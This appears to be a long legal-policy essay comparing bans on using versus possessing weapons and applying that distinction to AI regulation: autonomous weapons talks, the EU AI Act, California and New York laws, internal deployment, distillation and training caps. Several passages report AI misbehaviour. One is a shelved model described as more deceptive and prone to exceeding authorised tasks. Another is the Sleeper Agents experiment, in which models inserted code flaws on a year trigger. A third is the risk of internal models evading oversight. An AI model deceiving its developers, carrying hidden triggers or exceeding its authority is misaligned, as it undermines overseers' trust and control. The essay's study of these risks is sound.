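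The study's Rule 73 forbids the use of biological weapons, Rule 74 the use of chemical weapons, and Rule 86 the use of lasers designed to blind. None of these rules mentions possession. This is only weak evidence that customary law allows it, because the study was meant to cover the conduct of war, not disarmament.

In *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) count 37 states that joined the Geneva Protocol but reserved a right to retaliate with biological weapons. Seventeen had since withdrawn that reservation. Of the other 20, all but Angola and Israel belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention and so could not lawfully possess such weapons. Angola joined the convention in 2016, leaving Israel as the only one of the 20 outside it.

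Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck also argue that three decades of efforts to eliminate biological weapons show that states think these weapons should not exist, and therefore that nobody may use them, even in a civil war. This argument derives a customary ban on use partly from a treaty ban on possession. Its inference about what governments believe is sensible, though most of those governments had already accepted the ban by treaty.

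The evidence on chemical weapons is better because armies have used them many times and other governments have responded. The ICRC's short guide to the treaty, *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the ban on use as binding on all states and on armed groups. Britain also regarded the ban as customary international law in its August 2013 legal position on the sarin attack at Ghouta.

Rule 86 has much less history behind it. Governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, only ten years before the study appeared, and no army was known to have used such a weapon in battle on any scale. *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* relies on a test from a 1969 judgment about the North Sea seabed. Under that test, a treaty rule can become custom within a short time if state practice, including that of the states whose interests the rule especially affects, is "both extensive and virtually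 uniform" and shows that states regard the rule as law.

For lasers, those states were presumably the few that had been developing them. China joined the protocol in 1998. The United States joined only in 2009, although the Pentagon had ruled out such weapons in the mid-1990s. These facts are consistent with a customary rule, but also with a decision that the weapons were not worth having.

### The American criticism

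In November 2006 the top lawyers of the US State Department and the Pentagon, John Bellinger and William Haynes, sent the ICRC a long critique of its study's method. They agreed that much of the law of war is customary, but thought the study had declared some rules to be custom on too little evidence. They wrote that it relied heavily on military manuals and General Assembly resolutions and gave too little weight to what armies do in battle. A state may put an instruction in its military manual as a matter of policy, without believing that the law requires it.

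They also objected that the study gave too little weight to states with extensive experience of war, and that it often inferred *opinio juris* from the same material it had used to show practice. If a government's signature on a treaty counts as both practice and proof of *opinio juris*, then requiring *opinio juris* as a separate element of custom adds nothing.

Henckaerts replied the following year that the researchers had examined conduct in battle as well as manuals, and that official statements are themselves a form of state practice. Conduct alone is also a poor guide to a prohibition, because obeying one leaves no act to observe. Every state has an interest in the laws of war, since any state may be attacked.

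The criticism weakens Rule 86 more than Rule 74. Without manuals and treaty signatures, little would support a customary ban on blinding lasers. The ban on chemical weapons would still be supported by a century of protests and denials following attacks, and the United States itself has accepted a customary ban of some kind since 1943.

### Nuclear weapons: a use ban that did not form

A ban on use does not become customary law just because it concerns use. In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court began by looking for a specific ban.

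Some governments argued that the Geneva Protocol and the older rules on poison already covered nuclear weapons because these weapons are poisonous. The Court disagreed because states had understood those rules to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, whereas a nuclear weapon kills mainly by blast and heat. The Court also considered the many treaties that limit the possession, testing or deployment of nuclear weapons. It held that these treaties might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

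The remaining possible basis for a ban was customary law. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which looks like uniform practice. Opponents of the weapons saw this as proof that states thought using them was unlawful. The nuclear powers and some of their allies replied that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence, and that the circumstances had fortunately never arisen. Because the two sides disagreed about the reason for non-use, the Court could not find *opinio juris*.

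Opponents also pointed to a series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that called the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The Court noted that many states had voted against them or abstained. It also found that the 1961 resolution undermined the argument because it applied general principles to nuclear weapons. If a specific rule had existed, the Assembly could have cited it. The judges concluded that a belief in such a rule was emerging, but that "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" hindered it.

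The general rules on civilians and suffering still applied to nuclear weapons. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), using them would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war. But the Court could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it.

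Some governments had argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use them, and that deterrence works only if others believe in that readiness. But whether that readiness is an unlawful threat depends on the intended use. If the use would be lawful self-defence, the readiness is lawful too.

Nuclear powers have since tried to prevent a customary ban from forming. Crawford, then a judge of the International Court of Justice, notes in *International Law and the Problem of Change* (2018) that Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan stated that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons does not contribute to customary law. He concludes that persistent objectors are an obstacle to a customary ban on possessing or using the weapons.

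Treaties forbid the use of landmines and cluster munitions, but several large military powers have stayed outside them and kept or used the weapons. The Red Cross study lists no general ban on using landmines, only duties such as taking particular care to limit their indiscriminate effects. A use ban seems to bind all states only when the states that have the weapon, or could easily get it, accept the ban.

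### War crimes under the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals rather than states. Article 8 lists the war crimes the court can try. They include using poison, poisoned weapons and certain gases, according to Finabel (2024), a European centre for cooperation between armies. The article covers six kinds of weapon.

| Crime: employing... | Wars between states | Civil wars |
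|---|---|---|
| Poison or poisoned weapons | Since the 1998 text | Added in 2010 |
| Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and similar liquids, materials or devices | Since the 1998 text | Added in 2010 |
| Bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body | Since the 1998 text | Added in 2010 |
| Biological weapons | Added in 2017 | Added in 2017 |
| Weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | Added in 2017 | Added in 2017 |
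| Lasers designed to blind permanently | Added in 2017 | Added in 2017 |

All six crimes consist of using the weapon, so a general who only stores biological weapons commits none of them. Article 8 also has a broader provision against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, but it applies only to weapons listed in an annex, which the parties have never adopted.

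The 1998 text of the Rome Statute does not name chemical or biological weapons, because several governments at the Rome conference would not accept a list that included them but left out nuclear weapons. The drafters instead copied the Geneva Protocol's wording on gas, which most lawyers think covers chemical weapons. A 2017 amendment added biological weapons.

The 2017 amendments apply only to parties to the Statute that accept them, and so far a minority have. The Court may not try the new crimes if they were committed by nationals of a party that has not accepted the amendments, or on that party's territory. When the parties adopted the amendments, they recorded their understanding that the same limit applies to states outside the Statute.

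Customary law may therefore forbid a state to use germ weapons even when the International Criminal Court cannot try the people who used them. The Court can also lack jurisdiction over the older crimes. Syria, for example, never joined the Rome Statute, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have let the Court investigate crimes there.

### Reaching possession through national law and the Security Council

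International law restricts possession by people outside governments. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons require each party to apply their bans to everyone on its territory, and the chemical convention requires criminal penalties. In Britain, for example, a person who possesses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life. But these duties come from the treaties, so they bind only the states that have joined them.

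The Security Council filled much of this gap in April 2004 with resolution 1540. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had recently been exposed for running a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires every state to ban non-state actors from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also guard related materials, control their export and give no support to non-state actors seeking such weapons.

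The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all UN members without their individual consent. The resolution is therefore the closest thing to a universal ban on possession. But it applies the ban only to non-state actors, defined as those acting without the lawful authority of any state, so it does not prohibit a government's own arsenal. The Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, are very unlikely to have voted for a resolution that banned their own weapons.

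The Council can also order a particular government to disarm. Resolution 1718 of 2006 requires North Korea to abandon its chemical weapons programme and stocks, and resolution 2118 of 2013 forbade Syria to keep such weapons. Any permanent member can veto these orders, so the Council is unlikely ever to impose one on a permanent member or its close ally.

### Does custom already ban possession?

Some lawyers argue that customary law now forbids states from possessing chemical or biological weapons. Crawford sees "growing support" for a customary ban on using chemical weapons in reprisal and, "almost as a corollary", on possessing them. If a state may not use a weapon even in retaliation, it has no lawful reason to keep it.

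State practice also seems to strongly support a ban on possessing chemical weapons that binds all states. Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Crawford finds that no state defends possessing chemical weapons, even as a deterrent. Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the convention, have all denied making or possessing them. Under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, these denials may confirm the rule against possession.

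Almost all of this practice comes from states that had already accepted a ban by treaty, so a party that destroys its gas shells may only be keeping its promise. The American lawyer Richard Baxter described the resulting paradox in 1970: as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose conduct could show that the rule also binds non-parties. Only a few governments are now outside the two conventions, and they have not clearly accepted a legal duty to disarm.

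Their denials are also ambiguous, since a government may deny having chemical weapons to avoid embarrassment, sanctions or an air strike. Crawford notes that Israel and North Korea still have reservations to the Geneva Protocol that imply a right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Egypt has long linked joining the Chemical Weapons Convention to Israel's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that Egypt thinks it has not yet accepted a legal duty not to possess chemical weapons.

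Syria provides perhaps the best evidence against a customary ban on possession. In July 2012, before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, its foreign ministry spokesman announced that it had chemical weapons and would use them only against a foreign attack. Western governments mainly warned Syria not to use the weapons or lose control of them. In resolution 2118, the Security Council determined that the *use* of chemical weapons anywhere threatens international peace, but it ordered only Syria to give up its stocks.

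Serbin makes the same distinction for North Korea, relying on custom for the duty not to use chemical weapons but on resolution 1718 for the duty to give them up. The Trench's *NPT Article VI and BTWC Article IX* rejects a related argument based on Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention, which commits parties to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons. The essay doubts that this commitment is evidence of custom.

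The customary ban on use is settled, but a customary ban on possession is at most emerging. The case for a possession ban is probably stronger for biological weapons than for chemical ones, because no government now claims to need biological weapons even for retaliation. But almost no state outside the treaties admits to having either, so the question may stay open until one does.

### Egypt, a state outside both conventions

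Egypt signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but never ratified it, and it has not signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is a party to the Geneva Protocol, without reservations. Egypt denies having chemical weapons, but suppose it had a depot of sarin shells.

| What Egypt might do with the shells | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| Fire them at another state's army | No, under the Geneva Protocol and custom |
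| Fire them at rebels in a civil war | No, under custom |
| Fire them in reply to a gas attack | No, on the prevailing view of custom |
| Give them to an armed group | No, under resolution 1540 |
| Let a private company make and own more | No, under resolution 1540 |
| Keep them in the depot | Probably yes |
| Have the army make more | Probably yes |

The second answer was much less clear when Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. The last two answers would change if Egypt joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

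A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it should refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to an online register of the Geneva Protocol's parties. Egypt has signed but not ratified the biological convention, so other governments could argue that it would breach this duty by building a biological arsenal. Israel is in the opposite position, having signed the chemical convention but not the biological one.

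If another government discovered the sarin shells, it could publish the evidence, impose its own sanctions or ask the Security Council to order Egypt to disarm. It could not demand an inspection, and it would struggle to show that Egypt had broken any law. If Egyptian forces fired one of the shells at an enemy, any government could immediately cite the ban on using chemical weapons as the rule Egypt had broken.

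## Bans on using and releasing AI

Most rules on artificial intelligence apply only when an army fires a weapon or a company sells a product. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons have mainly written rules about using them. In civilian law, the European Union bans selling or using certain AI systems, while California and New York make large developers publish how they manage risk. None of these rules stops a company from building and keeping a powerful model.

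### Which verbs the autonomous weapons text covers

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the convention that also contains the protocol on blinding lasers. The group began 2026 with a draft dated December 2025, its *Rolling text* (2025).

The draft forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or for some other reason cannot be used lawfully. It also forbids any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Under another paragraph, states would also "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that nobody could use lawfully, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

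The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed that paragraph on 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its report. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language (transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). But changing it to "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

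| Activity | December 2025 draft | After 3 September 2026 | Who wanted something different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Forbidden if the weapon or attack cannot comply with the laws of war | Kept | Russia saw no need for new prohibitions |
| Develop | Not forbidden, but states should review new weapons for legality | Still not forbidden | The Red Cross wanted a ban for weapons that target people |
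| Manufacture, acquire, stockpile | States refrain, if no lawful use is possible | Removed | Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal |
| Transfer | States refrain, if no lawful use is possible | Removed | Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers |

The dropped paragraph covered only weapons that no army could lawfully use anyway. But it would have let other governments object before an attack, on evidence such as a contract or a shipment. Without it, the text is close to a ban on use alone.

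In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. It doubts that a machine could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It also wants to limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the status of other objects can change. For example, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon.

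On the last day of the talks, Türkiye's delegate said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and development or require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. A few days later, Russia took the position that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how its forces keep human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

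### A definition based on capability

The September report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. The chair stressed that the designer's purpose does not matter. Under the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological conventions, by contrast, whether something is banned depends on its purpose.

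A capability test avoids arguments about what a designer intended, but it covers a lot of equipment. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari considers a network in which a sensor spots a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third machine fires. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance what the weapon consists of. A literal reading of the definition might include a sensor merely because it could contribute to an attack.

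States could accept such a broad definition partly because it brings few restrictions. An army may own any number of these systems. If a later treaty banned possession, the same definition would cover much of a modern army's equipment, and governments would probably dispute its exact wording.

### The November decision

By September more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was good enough to start negotiations from.

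In October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold also reports that on 29 October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

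That majority could not decide the matter, because the convention works by consensus and any party can block a proposal. On 20 November its review conference told the experts to continue drafting rules until 2028, but did not agree to negotiate a protocol. It left the experts to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

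Supporters therefore got Schialer's date but not the commitment to a treaty, and opponents will still have a veto in 2028. The campaign for a ban on weapons that target people has continued, for instance in the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog.

### Checking whether a human decided

A small drone could carry a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises armoured vehicles. It might have one setting in which it sends the operator a picture and waits for approval, and another in which it attacks without waiting. An army could switch the same drone from one setting to the other with a software update, or perhaps a menu option, so breakout time is practically zero.

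Investigators who reach the site of a drone strike find the same wreckage whether or not a person approved the strike. A laboratory can detect tear gas in the soil after an attack, but a missing approval leaves no physical trace. The drone's memory may have burned or be encrypted. The best records are on the attacker's computers, where the attacker can edit them.

Armies also have a practical reason to use the setting that lets weapons attack without human approval. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and drones in Ukraine already use software to finish an attack when this happens. A commander might begin a battle with a human approving every target, then let the drones continue without approval once the links fail.

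Even an accurate log may do little to settle whether a ban was broken. If an operator approves eighty targets in an hour, the log will show eighty human decisions, even though the operator spent an average of at most 45 seconds on each. The definition raises a similar problem because the chair distinguished between a particular formation that commanders have picked out and a class of targets from which the machine selects. An investigator would need the commander's orders to tell which applied.

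As a partial remedy, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggested that armed forces record the human decision behind each attack and seal the record with a cryptographic code that would expose later changes. They could keep the details secret unless someone challenged a particular attack. This would make it harder to invent an approval afterwards, but it would not show how carefully the operator reviewed the attack or reveal attacks that were never recorded. States that refuse to share source code would presumably also resist outside checks on the recording software.

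A use rule can still influence an army that wants to obey it, through its training, its lawyers and the design of its controls. But the December draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is a poor basis for restraint between enemies, because each side could sincerely think that its own control was appropriate and its opponent's was not. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people is clearer, though software that recognises tanks can be retrained to recognise soldiers.

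### The European Union's banned practices

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian AI, Article 5 bans practices including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

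For most of these practices, the Act forbids placing the system on the market, putting it into service and using it. "Placing on the market" means supplying it in the Union for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use, to a customer or for the provider's own use.

For live face recognition by police in public places, however, Article 5 forbids only the use, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped child. A company may develop and sell the equipment, and a police force may own it, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states own tear gas but not use it as a method of warfare.

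Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory may build a system that reads employees' emotions and test it on volunteers in a simulated office. It would probably lose the exemption if it tested the system on a real company's staff.

The newest prohibition in the EU's AI Act covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude pictures, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, introduced it.

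A rule on the finished app suits this harm fairly well. The image models behind such apps also retouch holiday photographs, so a ban on developing the technology would have stopped a lot of harmless work. Apps also have to advertise to find customers, and regulators can use the advertisements as evidence. The rule is hard to enforce against a person who runs a freely available model on a home computer, because there is no seller to fine. Images of child abuse are different because criminal law in EU countries already forbids making and possessing them. The research exclusion in the AI Act does not protect a developer who does either.

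### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise in certain ways, for example because the model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

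Those four activities cover nearly the whole life of a model. For example, someone might steal it from storage, or it might cause harm while the developer's own staff are using it. But SB 53 does not forbid any of the four. The definition determines which risks a large developer must address in a published safety framework.

California also requires the developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. In effect, each developer can write its own release ban. If its framework says it will not release a model that fails a certain test, releasing one could break the law. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

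New York's RAISE Act, as the state's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California generally allows 15 days to report incidents.

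| Law | What it forbids | What it requires | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Selling, putting into service or using listed systems | Nothing further | Research and development are mostly exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own published framework; misleading statements about risk | Framework, release reports, incident reports | Framework must cover internal use |
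| New York's RAISE Act | No general ban on dangerous models | Framework, incident reports | Depends largely on the framework |

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means a developer uses a model inside its own organisation without releasing it. Engineers may have the model write code, run experiments or help train the next model. An internal model can do harm even if no customer uses it, for instance by corrupting the company's research or helping an employee steal secrets. It may also have wider access to company systems than any outside user would get.

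California's SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties and covers internal use separately. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months.

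It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a memorandum on this question by Matteo Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The memorandum finds several ways to read the Act as covering such models. Perhaps the simplest relies on the definition of "putting into service", which includes supply "for own use". On this reading, a company puts a new AI system into service when it gives the system to its own engineers, even if it never releases it to customers.

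A company could reply that the Act exempts its system because its engineers use it for research. One exemption covers systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model that also writes code for the company's products does not easily fit that exemption. The other exemption covers work done before a system goes on the market or into service, so it would end when the company puts the system into service internally.

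The company has a better argument about models. The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot, from the general-purpose model inside it. Its rules on dangerous models apply when a company places the model on the market, and "putting into service" refers only to systems. The preamble says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could plausibly claim that exemption for an internal research model, though less easily if its products depend on the model. Apollo's broad reading is defensible for systems, but a court might well reject it for models.

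*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds three gaps in American and European rules. One is this uncertainty about scope, which may leave internal systems exempt from duties that lawmakers meant to impose. Another is that the rules often rely on an assessment of a model at a particular moment, while a company may keep retraining its internal model or connecting it to new tools, so the assessment may be out of date within months.

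The third gap is in information, because regulators may not know that an internal model exists unless the developer tells them. With a public model, outside researchers can test it and customers complain when it misbehaves. California's summaries narrow this gap, but developers write them.

### The teacher that nobody sells

Suppose a company trains a large model and never releases it. The company uses it to generate a huge collection of worked answers, trains a smaller model on them, and sells the smaller model. This process, called distillation, can transfer much of the large model's ability to one that is far cheaper to run.

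The amounts of computation below are invented. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each token (a fragment of text), and generating text takes two.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 6 × 10¹² parameters × 5 × 10¹³ tokens | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Teacher writes the answers | 2 × 10¹² parameters × 5 × 10¹¹ tokens | 1 × 10²⁴ |
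| Train the student | 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 10¹³ tokens | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| **Student's total, with the answers** | | **4 × 10²⁴** |

The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, which gives its provider extra safety duties. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the student's total includes the computation used to generate the teacher's answers. The preamble does not mention the computation used to train the teacher. The student's total is 4 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. If the teacher's training counted too, the student's total would be about thirty times the threshold.

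The teacher model is well above the threshold, but nobody has placed it on the market. The company would say that the Act's duties for models therefore do not apply. A regulator could answer that the teacher was essential to a product, so its use was not "purely internal". No sentence in the Act clearly settles the case.

The ordinary duties for general-purpose models would still apply to the student model. Its provider must publish a summary of the training data, and the Commission's template for this summary covers data from the provider's own unreleased models. The public might learn from the summary that a teacher model exists, but not whether it is safe.

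In California, the teacher is a frontier model whether or not the company sells it. The company must cover its internal use of the teacher in its framework and send the state its risk summaries. It does not have to publish a release report on the teacher, though the teacher is the more dangerous model, because the company has not deployed it. California hardly regulates the student, which is the model people buy, and the company does not have to publish a release report on it because it is too small.

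New York's 2025 bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. It also defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating it. Under that bill, the company could not have avoided the rules just by selling the student alone, though it might still have argued that the teacher was only a tool for developing other models.

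### A finished model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

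Withholding the model kept these faults away from the public. Customers could not give it access to their email or bank accounts, where it might have exceeded its instructions. Criminals could not look for ways around its safeguards, and rival companies could not use its answers to train their own models. OpenAI also gave up any revenue from the release, which makes the decision more convincing than a promise to be careful.

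But a company that decides not to release a model still has it. In arms control terms, OpenAI had a finished weapon in storage and could deploy it almost at once. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can stay on the company's servers, where a spy might steal them or an engineer might run them. The company also keeps the training methods and what it learned from the failed tests. It could use the shelved model to write training data, like the teacher above, or change its mind and release it later.

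The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came quickly and was public in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) records. The delay may have given OpenAI time to fix the faults, as a release test should. It did little to slow the development of more capable models, and was not meant to.

The test also came after training, when the model already posed risks inside the company. A company that worries mainly about misuse by customers can reasonably wait until then, but the danger from a model that might deceive its own developers starts earlier.

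### Why regulate at release

A release leaves clear evidence. The company announces a date, and a regulator can buy access, test the product and compare the results with the company's claims. Nobody has to enter a laboratory or read source code, so the transparency–security trade-off is mild. Outsiders can repeat the tests, which makes it harder for a company to dispute the results or for a government to invent them.

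Release rules are also fairly easy to administer. Developers train many experimental models and sell only a few, so a test at release applies to far fewer models than a licence for every training run. Regulators can more easily judge a product with a known purpose and known users than guess what an unfinished model will be able to do.

The most important issue for scientists is freedom of research, including research on safety. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Unless carefully worded, a ban on developing deceptive models would have forbidden the experiment that exposed this problem, while a ban on releasing them would have allowed it.

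These advantages are greatest for a product that the seller can withdraw. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can switch the model off when a fault appears. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and no regulator can recall every copy. A rule for published weights therefore has to require tests before publication, because a later fine would leave the model in circulation.

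Release rules also change what companies find profitable. A developer that considers the tests too slow or too strict can keep its best model for its own work and sell models trained to imitate it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to find out what the company runs internally. That would give up some of the low cost and clear evidence that made release attractive to regulate.

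## Bans on training, holding and researching advanced AI

A rule on release does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. Several proposals would therefore apply earlier, to the training of powerful models, the chips used to train them or the research used to develop them. No treaty yet contains such a rule.

### Arms control verbs applied to AI

Developing a weapon and producing it are usually separate steps, but for an AI model they are almost the same step. Training is the long and expensive part, with chips often taking weeks or months to adjust the model's weights. Once training ends, anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file. Governments can also restrict the chips used for training, much as nuclear agreements restrict centrifuges.

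| Treaty verb | What it means for AI | Physical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Inventing better training methods | Almost none for small experiments |
| Develop | Training a model | Many chips drawing power for days or months |
| Produce | Copying the weights | None |
| Possess the weapon | Holding the weights | None beyond a storage drive |
| Possess the means to make it | Holding AI chips | Sales records and, at large sites, buildings, cooling and power lines |

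Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need conspicuous infrastructure, states can deny advanced chips to others, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform. The other three are much harder to see, withhold or measure.

A ban on possessing model weights would be especially hard to verify. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. An inspector who watches a company erase a model learns nothing about copies elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium a country declares with what its plants could have made, but copying a model uses up no material that inspectors could account for in this way. The closest comparison among weapons is probably anthrax,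 because a laboratory can grow any quantity of it from a single vial.

### A draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty's first article forbids parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

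Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The working rules are therefore based on the number of computing operations and chips. The unit for chips is Nvidia's H100 processor, sixteen of which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
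| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Other training | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Small training runs | Below 10²² operations | Free |
| Holding connected chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft would limit further training of these models but would not take them away. Many of their developers have published the weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using them. Companies could keep running existing chatbots at monitored sites.

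The draft therefore bans training and controls chips, but has no workable ban on possessing weights. The chip rule would not indirectly prevent possession either, because a cluster of sixteen H100s is small enough to escape monitoring and has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just about enough to hold the trillion-parameter model above.

The draft also departs from the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological conventions. It treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. Inspectors therefore do not have to establish intent, but harmless large projects need an exemption. A technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto them.

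Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. It is a poor precedent because it bans only use and transfer. They note that its wording would not stop anyone from testing a laser or making one by accident, but it also would not stop a party from making one on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match because it bans development.

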